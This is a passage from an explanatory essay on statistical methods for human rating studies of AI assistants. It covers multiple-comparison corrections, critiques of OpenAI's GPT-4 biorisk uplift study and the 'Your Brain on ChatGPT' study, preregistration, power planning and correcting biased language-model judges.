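Frane also describes a variant of testing in a fixed order. Researchers run the most important test at the full 0.05, and if it succeeds, they correct the other tests for the number that remain. If the team had named trust as the most important test in advance, trust would pass at 0.05, and thoroughness and detail would pass at 0.05/11 = 0.0045.

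If a dated plan named trust as the primary outcome, Rothman, Rubin, Frane and the FDA could all accept a test of trust at 0.05. Without such a plan, Rothman would still leave the test uncorrected, and so would Rubin if the claim is only about trust, but Frane and the FDA would correct it.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological risk

These disagreements affected a public judgement about AI safety in January 2024. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI reported an **uplift study**, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI assistance. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, which is now far out of date.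 The experts' version did not refuse questions.

Each participant did five research tasks. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which answers came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, for each combination of metric, task and group. With a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. Five metrics, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, which would put the threshold at 0.001, but OpenAI doesn't state how many it corrected for. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

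In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that were the only difference it had tested. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both together.

The choice of family matters a great deal in a study of this size. The table shows the approximate power of a one-sided test if GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation in both groups:

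| Family | Tests | Threshold | Power of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, experts and students together | 1 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Total accuracy in each group | 2 | 0.025 | 41% |
| Total score on each metric in each group | 10 | 0.005 | 19% |
| Each metric on each task in each group | 50 | 0.001 | 8% |

At the last threshold, a test would have 80% power only if the true effect were about 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects.

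#### Marcus's objections

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had analysed its data wrongly and understated the risk. His main objection is that Bonferroni corrections are meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious question, whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test.

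This is a strong argument if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its primary outcome before seeing the data. But the report presents accuracy as one of five metrics and doesn't mention a preregistered primary outcome. Asking an obvious question is no substitute for choosing the outcome in advance, because someone could have found completeness or speed just as obvious if the results had favoured those. Planning all the tests in advance isn't enough either because, as Frane stresses, fifty planned tests give as many chances of a false positive as fifty unplanned ones.

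The uncorrected result may also be weaker than it sounds. A one-sided test at 0.05 is as lenient as a two-sided test at 0.10, and the FDA normally expects 0.025 for one-sided tests. OpenAI doesn't give the p-value for total accuracy, so readers can't tell whether it would meet the FDA's threshold. Walsh (2024) writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been significant without the correction, but in its footnote OpenAI says this only of total accuracy.

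Marcus describes the correction as the opposite of p-hacking (trying many analyses until one is significant), although he thinks OpenAI probably did it by accident. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, calls this opposite practice "null hacking" and gives an example from a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in children. One analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.59 (interval 1.17 to 2.17), and another gave 1.61 (interval 0.997 to 2.59). The second interval just includes 1, the value for no difference, so the change of method made the result non-significant while hardly affecting the estimate. OpenAI's footnote is evidence against deliberate null hacking, since it contained the result that critics needed.

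Marcus is also right that a non-significant result can't show that GPT-4 has no effect, particularly with 25 people in each condition. The same problem affects OpenAI's claim of "at most" a mild uplift. If the footnote refers to the experts and their difference was only just significant at 0.05, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points on a 10-point item, and 1.9 points would not be a mild uplift. OpenAI would have needed a one-sided equivalence test to support an upper limit.

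OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each of five tasks, and among the experts, the group with GPT-4 did better on all five. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing on tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, but the comparison fails because the same people did all five tasks. If the experts with GPT-4 happened to be better biologists, they would probably have led on every task without its help.

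If scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, a given group will have the higher average on all five by chance about 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 17%. Marcus also quotes a colleague who expected a "massively significant" overall effect because nine of ten comparisons favoured GPT-4. If the tasks were independent, at least nine of ten would favour it by chance about 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, this would happen 8% of the time. OpenAI says it published raw data, so it should be possible to check the true correlation.

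The other weak argument is about a single task. Of the 25 experts with GPT-4, 4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus writes that the experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed. An exact one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.17, so a gap this large would be unsurprising if GPT-4 made no difference. He also picked this comparison because it stood out, which is a reason to apply a correction.

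#### Misses and false alarms

OpenAI makes a better argument against its own analysis when it points out that standard methods mainly guard against false positives, although a false negative may be much more harmful in a test meant to warn of danger.

The size of this imbalance determines whether the strict threshold made sense. In a single test among the experts, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.1% when there is no uplift. It also raises the chance of missing a real uplift of half a standard deviation from 46% to 92%. If such an uplift is as likely as no uplift, the lower threshold is better only if a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a miss. If the chance of such an uplift were only one in ten, the lower threshold would be better as soon as a false alarm was slightly worse than a miss. OpenAI considers a miss worse than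 a false alarm, which is the reverse of what this correction requires.

Dropping the correction and keeping all 50 tests would not have worked either. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Even Rubin wants a correction when one significant result among several tests is enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming one total score in advance, like the primary outcome in the 2026 trial with laboratory novices, and choosing a threshold that reflected the harm of false alarms and missed effects.

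The scoring probably reduced the study's power too. Walsh notes that someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, even if those steps were correct. One mistake could therefore give different scores to two people who knew almost the same amount, which adds noise.

Choosing which tests to count together would not settle what a higher score meant. Experts with GPT-4 gained 0.82 points for completeness and students with GPT-4 gained 0.41, but people with GPT-4 also tended to write longer answers. OpenAI says they may simply have written down more of what they found. The invented team has the same problem with its longer answers.

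### Tests that nobody reports

OpenAI described its tests well enough for critics to argue about them. Researchers can also run, or be ready to run, tests they don't report, and no one can correct for those without knowing what they were.

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with 20 people per condition and no real effects. Choosing between two related outcomes raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Testing, then adding ten people per condition if the result was not significant, raised it to 7.7%. When researchers could do both, and could also adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 61%. Simmons and his colleagues also used this kind of freedom with real participants to get a statistically significant but impossible result, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half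 younger (p = 0.04).

*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) treats this as an ordinary multiple testing problem, in which each combination of choices is one test. Suppose the invented team analysed trust in six ways: with a t-test, a rank test and an ordinal model, each with and without the people who finished fastest. If the team reports only the smallest p-value, it can correct for the selection by shuffling as in Westfall and Young's permutation method and repeating all six analyses in each shuffle. The correction would be mild because all six use nearly the same ratings, but it works only if the team discloses every analysis it ran.

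#### One test can have the error rate of several

Researchers may make a selection without realising it. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when researchers had their hypothesis beforehand and analyse their data only once. It arises if they would have done a different analysis had the data come out differently.

Suppose the invented team looks at the averages before testing anything. It sees a larger difference for trust than for "would use again", decides that trust better measures its idea, and runs one t-test on trust. If the two items have the same spread and are independent, and the versions don't differ on either, that test has nearly a 10% chance of a false positive, the same as if the team had tested both items and reported the smaller p-value. The team could still honestly say that it ran one test and that its hypothesis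 was always about users' attitudes.

A written plan helps here only if it makes a specific prediction, such as "the average answer to the trust item will be higher." A vaguer prediction, such as "users will respond better to the uncertain version," would fit either item.

#### Hypotheses written after the results

The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known", to describe presenting an explanation of the data as if it had been a prediction. For example, after seeing that thoroughness had the smallest p-value, the invented team could easily write an introduction arguing that statements of uncertainty make an assistant seem careful, and then report that the thoroughness ratings confirmed this.

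The difference in thoroughness ratings remains significant even after correcting for twelve tests, so it is probably real. But the correction does not make the team's explanation for the difference any better tested. The team chose that explanation because it fitted the result, and could have found an equally plausible one for higher ratings of politeness or clarity. Frane warns that when researchers plan no specific tests, the number of possible tests may be impossible to determine. Correcting only for the tests they formally ran then gives a false sense of security.

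In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), Rubin argues that unreported tests do not always raise the error rate, because the rate for a decision about one hypothesis stays at 5% even if the researcher made other such decisions and did not report them. This is correct for a hypothesis and test fixed in advance. But it is little help to someone reading a paper that reports only the smallest of twelve p-values. That reader needs to know the chance of at least one false positive in twelve independent tests, which is 46%.

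### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The debate over *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely discussed study of essay writing, covered the number of tests, unclear reporting and the meaning of the outcomes. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they wrote essays. Fifty-four people took part in three sessions, 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 using neither. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The researchers reported weaker connections between brain regions, poorer recall and less sense of ownership among ChatGPT users. They concluded that relying on the tool may build up a "cognitive debt".

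Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Commentary on Kosmyna*, praise the data set but question many of the conclusions. They calculate that detecting a medium effect with 95% power would take about 159 people. The more usual 80% power would take about 100 under the same assumptions, roughly twice as many as the study had. The fourth session had even less power, with only nine people in each group if the groups were equal, and some comparisons of essay topics used two to four essays per group.

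The brain results depend on how the researchers counted their tests. They ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, which test for differences among several averages, on connections between pairs of electrodes. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper does not make clear how the researchers selected these analyses. The paper mentions controlling the false discovery rate when there were multiple comparisons, but it does not give the level used or identify which tests the correction covered. It compares p-values with 0.05.

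If none of 1,000 effects were real, about 50 uncorrected tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% had covered all 1,000 tests and 100 had passed, the p-value threshold would have been 0.005. A result with a p-value of 0.03 would count as a finding without the correction but not with it, so readers need to know which analysis was used.

A count of significant connections is also hard to interpret. As Stanković and colleagues explain, a connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. The count therefore does not measure how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the count was higher for the ChatGPT group than for the group that used no tools.

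One behavioural result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. An exact test of 15 against 2 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.00003. It is less certain what the result shows about learning, because people remember sentences better when they have composed them, and Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence is a good measure of understanding.

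The commentary makes a statistical mistake of its own when it takes the p-value of 1 for the difference between the search engine group and the group without tools as "indicating a null effect", and uses this to argue against the idea of cognitive debt. Two of the 18 people in each group failed, so the observed difference was zero. But with so few people, the true difference could still be about 20 percentage points in either direction.

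Its criticism of how the researchers interpreted the interviews is more convincing. The researchers inferred that ChatGPT users had a "diminished sense of cognitive agency", but the questions were about whether people felt they had written the essay. Someone who used ChatGPT for much of the text and claims only part of the authorship may be accurately reporting who wrote it, and that answer doesn't show that they felt less in control of their own thinking. A revised paper could state which corrections the researchers used, but finding out about agency would take a new study that asks about it directly.

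## How to plan, analyse and report a rating study

Unclear reporting and mistakes are both common in studies with human raters. In the ReproHum project, 20 laboratories set out to repeat experiments in which people had judged computer-generated text. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes the first six experiments, which the project had selected systematically from papers published between 2018 and 2022, and reports at least one flaw in each.

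In one case, the analysis code kept only the last error a rater marked in each sentence, so it undercounted errors. In three of the six experiments, the researchers excluded people or ratings inappropriately. Some researchers removed participants whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, which can pull the results towards those expectations. One paper reported 50 texts per condition when there were 25. Reviewers could not have spotted most of these flaws by reading the papers.

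A flawed study can still reach a correct conclusion. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-checking verdict for each of 40 inputs, and the results supported the original conclusions. But few studies can be checked this way, because only 13% of the authors contacted by the ReproHum project were willing and able to supply what was needed to repeat their work.

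Papers also leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the ratings. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks for human raters or labellers in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of the tasks, but provided the instructions for only 34%, gave people's language proficiency for 24% and described any training for 19%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset. The language model's answers matched a human consensus only about 80% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but these errors alone can't explain such large gaps.

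Checklists have not solved the problem. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the field's conferences, introduced one for authors in 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting did not improve substantially right away, and that it then improved more slowly than it had before the checklist. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how researchers evaluate long generated texts, also notes that reporting frameworks have not fully fixed the underlying problems.

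Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, compared the checklists of ACL and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with 22 long-standing concerns about evaluation. Neither checklist covers power, significance thresholds or whether the experiment isolates the factor being tested. A team could therefore answer every question on either list and still run the invented study unchanged.

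### A plan for the uncertain assistant

#### The claim and what would count against it

The invented team originally claimed that people trust the uncertain version more because it seems honest. Testing this takes two experiments. The first, the two-by-two experiment with short and long answers, tests only whether stating uncertainty raises trust when answers are equally long. If it does, a second experiment can test whether seeming honest is the reason.

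The team also writes down what would count against this claim. If the whole 95% interval for the effect lies below the smallest difference that matters, any gain in trust is too small to be useful. The study could also fail because people don't notice the statements of uncertainty, in which case the team can learn little from the ratings about how people react to them. The questionnaire therefore ends by asking whether the assistant said how sure it was.

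#### One primary outcome

The primary outcome is a trust score, the average of three 7-point items. People rate each answer on these items straight after reading it, before any other question can influence their ratings.

The original questionnaire had eleven other items. The team keeps three as secondary outcomes: perceived honesty, competence and "would use again". It will test them only if the trust result is significant, using Holm's method. This keeps the family-wise error rate for the four outcomes at or below 5%.

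The team treats thoroughness, detail, politeness, clarity and perceived accuracy as exploratory. It will report estimates and intervals for these items and label the results as leads to test in later studies. It drops enjoyment, creativity and safety because no result on those items would change its conclusions.

#### The smallest effect that matters

The team chooses half a point on the trust score because statements of uncertainty take time to read, and its designers say they would not add them for a smaller gain. Another team could reasonably choose a different number, but it should not simply adopt an earlier result, such as the original study's 0.97 points.

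#### How many people and how many prompts

Each person will use one version and rate five of its answers, and all four versions will answer the same prompts. The team can find the power of such a design by simulation:

1. Generate ratings for a study of the planned size in which stating uncertainty raises trust by 0.5 points. Give each rater a random level of generosity and each answer a random quality, add further noise, and round the results to scores that people can actually give.
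2. Analyse the ratings exactly as planned and record whether the effect is significant.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
4. Do the same with a true effect of zero. If clearly more than 5% of the results are significant, the analysis is faulty.

The variance formula for raters and answers gives a good first approximation. The table assumes that single trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, that differences between raters account for 30% of the variance, and that differences in how well a version happens to answer a particular prompt account for 10%.

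| People per version | 10 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 65% | 67% |
| 40 | 70% | 89% | 91% |
| 80 | 82% | 99% | over 99% |

With 40 people per version and ten prompts, the team gains more power by adding 40 prompts than by doubling the number of people. With only ten prompts, it would need about 170 people per version to reach 89% power.

The team chooses 40 people per version, or 160 in all, and 50 prompts. It must prepare 200 answers and check that their lengths match. Using 100 prompts would double this work and raise power by only two percentage points. If stating uncertainty has no effect, the 95% interval will be about ±0.31 points and will exclude a half-point gain 89% of the time.

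#### The analysis model

The team uses a mixed-effects model:

trust = β₀ + β₁U + β₂L + β₃UL + u + (w₀ + w₁U + w₂L + w₃UL) + e

U is ½ for answers that state uncertainty and −½ for those that don't, and L is ½ for long answers and −½ for short ones. As in the earlier model, u varies between raters, the terms in brackets vary between prompts, and e is the remaining noise.

The primary test is of β₁, which with this coding is the effect of stating uncertainty averaged over short and long answers. If the team coded U and L each as 0 or 1, β₁ would be the effect in short answers only, which is a different effect and is estimated less precisely. If the preregistration specifies only "a mixed-effects model", the team can choose between the two effects after seeing both estimates.

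### The preregistration

The team can put the whole plan on one page:

> 1. Claim: stating uncertainty raises trust in answers of equal length.
> 2. Participants: 160 adults who use a chatbot at least once a month, with 40 assigned at random to each of four versions. Each person rates answers to 5 of 50 prompts.
> 3. Primary outcome: the average of three trust items, each rated from 1 to 7.
> 4. Primary test: we will use the attached model to test the effect of stating uncertainty, averaged over short and long answers, with a two-sided threshold of 0.05.
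> 5. Interpretation: an interval wholly above 0 supports the claim. An interval wholly below 0.5 means that any gain is too small to matter. Both can be true. If neither is, the study is inconclusive.
> 6. Secondary outcomes: we will test perceived honesty, competence and "would use again", with Holm's correction, only if the primary test is significant.
> 7. Exploratory outcomes: thoroughness, detail, politeness, clarity and perceived accuracy.
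> 8. Exclusions: we will exclude and replace anyone who fails the attention check, which comes before random assignment.
> 9. Stopping: we will stop at 160 complete responses and will not compare the versions before then.
> 10. Existing data: we have data from a pilot with 12 people, which we will not include.

Following the eighth point avoids the problem in Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall's study of chatbot labels, where exclusions after random assignment left one group about twice as large as the other.

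Before filing the plan, the team asks the 12 pilot participants to think aloud as they fill in the questionnaire. This shows whether they understand the items and whether nearly everyone chooses 6 or 7, which would leave little room for an improvement. The pilot also tests the form. In one experiment that Thomson and colleagues examined, raters had to type a comma-separated list of scores, one for each sentence, and some entered two scores for three sentences. Running the full analysis on the pilot data can also expose errors in the code. Twelve people are far too few to estimate the effect, so the pilot should not change the planned sample size unless the ratings vary much more than expected.

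Preregistration probably reduces selective reporting. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites research showing that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. But researchers choose whether to preregister, so part of the difference could be because more careful researchers choose to do it.

### Two ways to report the same result

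Suppose the study finds a rise in trust of 0.36 points. A team that overclaims might write:

> Our hypothesis was confirmed. Stating uncertainty significantly increased trust (p = 0.023), showing that users reward honesty in AI. Users were also significantly more willing to use the assistant again, and its perceived competence was unaffected. AI assistants should always state their uncertainty.

A sound report of the same data would be:

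> In our preregistered primary test, trust was 0.36 points higher on a 7-point scale when the assistant stated its uncertainty than when it gave equally long answers without doing so (95% interval 0.05 to 0.67, p = 0.023). The interval includes both negligible gains and gains above 0.5 points, the smallest we consider useful. Willingness to use the assistant again was 0.40 points higher (Holm-adjusted p = 0.035). Perceived honesty was 0.22 points higher (95% interval −0.09 to 0.53), so we cannot say whether people found the assistant more honest. The study did not test why trust was higher. It covered only one way of stating uncertainty, 50 everyday questions and people who already use chatbots.

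The first version gives a reason that the study did not test, treats a non-significant difference in competence as no difference, and makes a recommendation for all assistants without mentioning how small the gain might be. A designer could use the second version, which suggests that stating uncertainty is unlikely to reduce trust in this setting and that a larger study would be needed to find out whether the gain is worth the extra reading.

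According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a well-supported claim should fit into a sentence that names the people and task, the change the researchers made, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison and the period studied. "Users reward honesty in AI" fails this check because it has no comparison or estimate.

### What recent guidelines ask for

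That paper's 33 guidelines for trials in which people work with or without AI include most of the steps in the team's plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for the reports in which AI companies describe tests of whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It mainly covers tests of the model alone, with preliminary advice on studies of people in an appendix, but much of its checklist would still improve a rating study.

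| | The 2026 principles | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Design, analysis and reporting | Reporting only |
| Before the study | One primary outcome, expected effects and ways the study could fail | Results that would rule a capability in or out, and whether the falsification conditions were preregistered |
| Precision | Power analysis, effect sizes and intervals | Number of test questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
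| Graders | Unaware of the condition, with a minimum level of agreement | Who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed |
| Openness | Public data, code and materials | An example question and answer, with sensitive details going to an independent third party |

Under STREAM, companies should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean. Few rating studies do this, and it would have been useful in the brain study of ChatGPT users, where people disagreed about what the outcomes meant.

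The 2026 principles set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early studies in a young field set precedents. The paper advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at the 0.005 threshold takes roughly 170 to 300 people per condition in a simple comparison with one rating per person. The stricter threshold would lower the power of the invented team's planned study from 89% to 65%, and its p-value of 0.023 would count only as suggestive. The threshold makes sense for a result that will directly guide a decision about safety. It is harder to justify for the team, which can run a second study before it changes its product.

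The advice to set a minimum level of agreement, for which the paper gives 0.70 as an example, suits graders who check answers against a known standard. It suits ratings of trust less well because people differ in what they trust. In Steen and Markert's study of summaries, raters agreed poorly on individual texts, yet the average scores of the systems were very stable. A team that insisted on high agreement might discard useful data or, worse, exclude the people who disagree.

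Nobody has yet shown that following either document improves studies. The principles paper says its framework still needs testing, and the modest change after the ACL checklist is a reason not to expect too much from guidelines alone.

### The case for description instead of testing

Some researchers think formal tests are the wrong aim for studies of AI assistance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, now an old model.

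The results favoured ChatGPT on every measure, but only slightly:

| People who succeeded | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that seeking statistical power makes little sense in such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do at each step, and give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the counts.

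The researchers' own observations added details that a p-value would not have shown. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. With o1 this problem seemed to go away, but people said its long replies slowed them down. These details suggest where AI helps or hinders a beginner.

The argument against testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and to use a test, since a test compares the gap between groups with the variation between people. Suppose four of the ten would have finished on the first attempt whatever help they had. Random assignment would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. A reader given only a vivid description of the three successes might not realise how easily they could have happened by chance. With five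 people per group, a two-sided exact test can be significant only if the groups differ by at least four successes, so a test in this study had little chance of detecting a difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a rule for sample size. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they would start with about 100 people, to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people, and comparing two groups takes many more.

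Description is the right choice for a pilot of ten people. The researchers say only that their results are consistent with uplift, and they accept that measuring its size would take more participants. A larger trial can combine description with measurement, and the 2026 principles recommend collecting interviews and recordings alongside the main outcome. If the invented team had asked its first 40 participants why they trusted the assistant, and many had mentioned how detailed the answers were, it would have had good reason to suspect length before looking at any p-values.

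### Language models as additional judges

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers have a language model score the answers. They typically check it against a small set of human ratings, report high agreement, and run their statistical tests on the model's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this is unsafe. In simulations with Likert ratings and biased judges, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

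For example, suppose that two versions of an assistant are equally good, but a judge scores one of them 0.2 points too high because it favours that version's wording. A shift this small barely affects the judge's agreement with people. But if the judge scores 500 answers per version, with a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error of the difference is only 0.09, and a t-test would find a significant difference about 62% of the time. Scoring more answers or using a more consistent judge would make the bias easier to detect and mistake for a real effect, because both reduce the noise that can partly hide it.

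#### Correcting the judge with human ratings

**Prediction-powered inference** uses a random subset of answers that people have also rated to estimate the judge's error:

corrected average = judge's average over all answers + average of (human rating − judge's rating) over the subset

Suppose the judge's average ratings are 5.4 for one version and 5.2 for the other. In the subset, people rate the first version's answers 0.2 points lower on average than the judge does, and rate the second version's answers the same as the judge does. The corrected averages are both 5.2, so the difference disappears. The method works without knowing what caused the bias. It also widens the confidence interval, because the subset gives only an estimate of the judge's error.

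Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies this correction to nine common tests. One demonstration used 860 real student essays on four topics, all scored by trained raters. The raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores of six language models did (p = 0.00019). This happened even though the models' agreement with a human-rated subset was 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial. Correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random subsets, 5% gave a significant result.

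How much the judge adds depends on how well its scores predict human ratings. If people rate n of the N answers in a condition, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of human ratings is approximately

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

When ρ² = 0.4, 30 human ratings combined with automatic scores for 300 answers are as informative as 47 human ratings, so the automatic scores add the equivalent of only 17. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher and useless when it is below 0.2. He recommends collecting at least 30 human ratings per condition, on randomly chosen answers, and developing the judge's prompt on separate answers. If researchers adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with the human ratings used for the correction, the correction will underestimate the judge's error.

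The correction treats the human ratings as the truth, so if three people rate the whole subset, the corrected result still reflects the tastes of those three. The invented team has another reason for caution, because its primary outcome is how much users trust the assistant. A language model's ratings can help predict that trust, but they are not ratings by users.

#### Why preregistration protects less

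Preregistration works because researchers can't analyse data that don't exist yet. A language-model judge weakens this protection because researchers who already have the answers to be rated can try dozens of judge prompts, keep the one that favours their hypothesis, and preregister it as their plan. The later test would repeat a result they had already seen.

The choice of settings can greatly affect the results. In a related experiment, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. She ran the test in 2,430 ways, varying the model, prompt and other reasonable choices, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Her preregistration template therefore requires researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and the exact prompt and version of any judge.

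Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter solution in which researchers fix their prompt and analysis, define which future models qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which people had almost certainly written. In the other, models compared food diaries from pairs of days on which calorie intake did not differ on average.

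The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

That is a considerable improvement, but about a quarter of the false effects remained. Biases that many models share, such as a preference for long answers, would be especially likely to carry over. New human ratings also protect against these shared biases. If the invented team uses a judge for a secondary outcome such as thoroughness, it can fix the prompt and model version in its preregistration, and only then choose a random subset of answers for people to rate. The team could still have picked the prompt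 that most favoured its hypothesis, but the correction would remove most of the advantage, because no one could have fitted the prompt to ratings that didn't exist yet.
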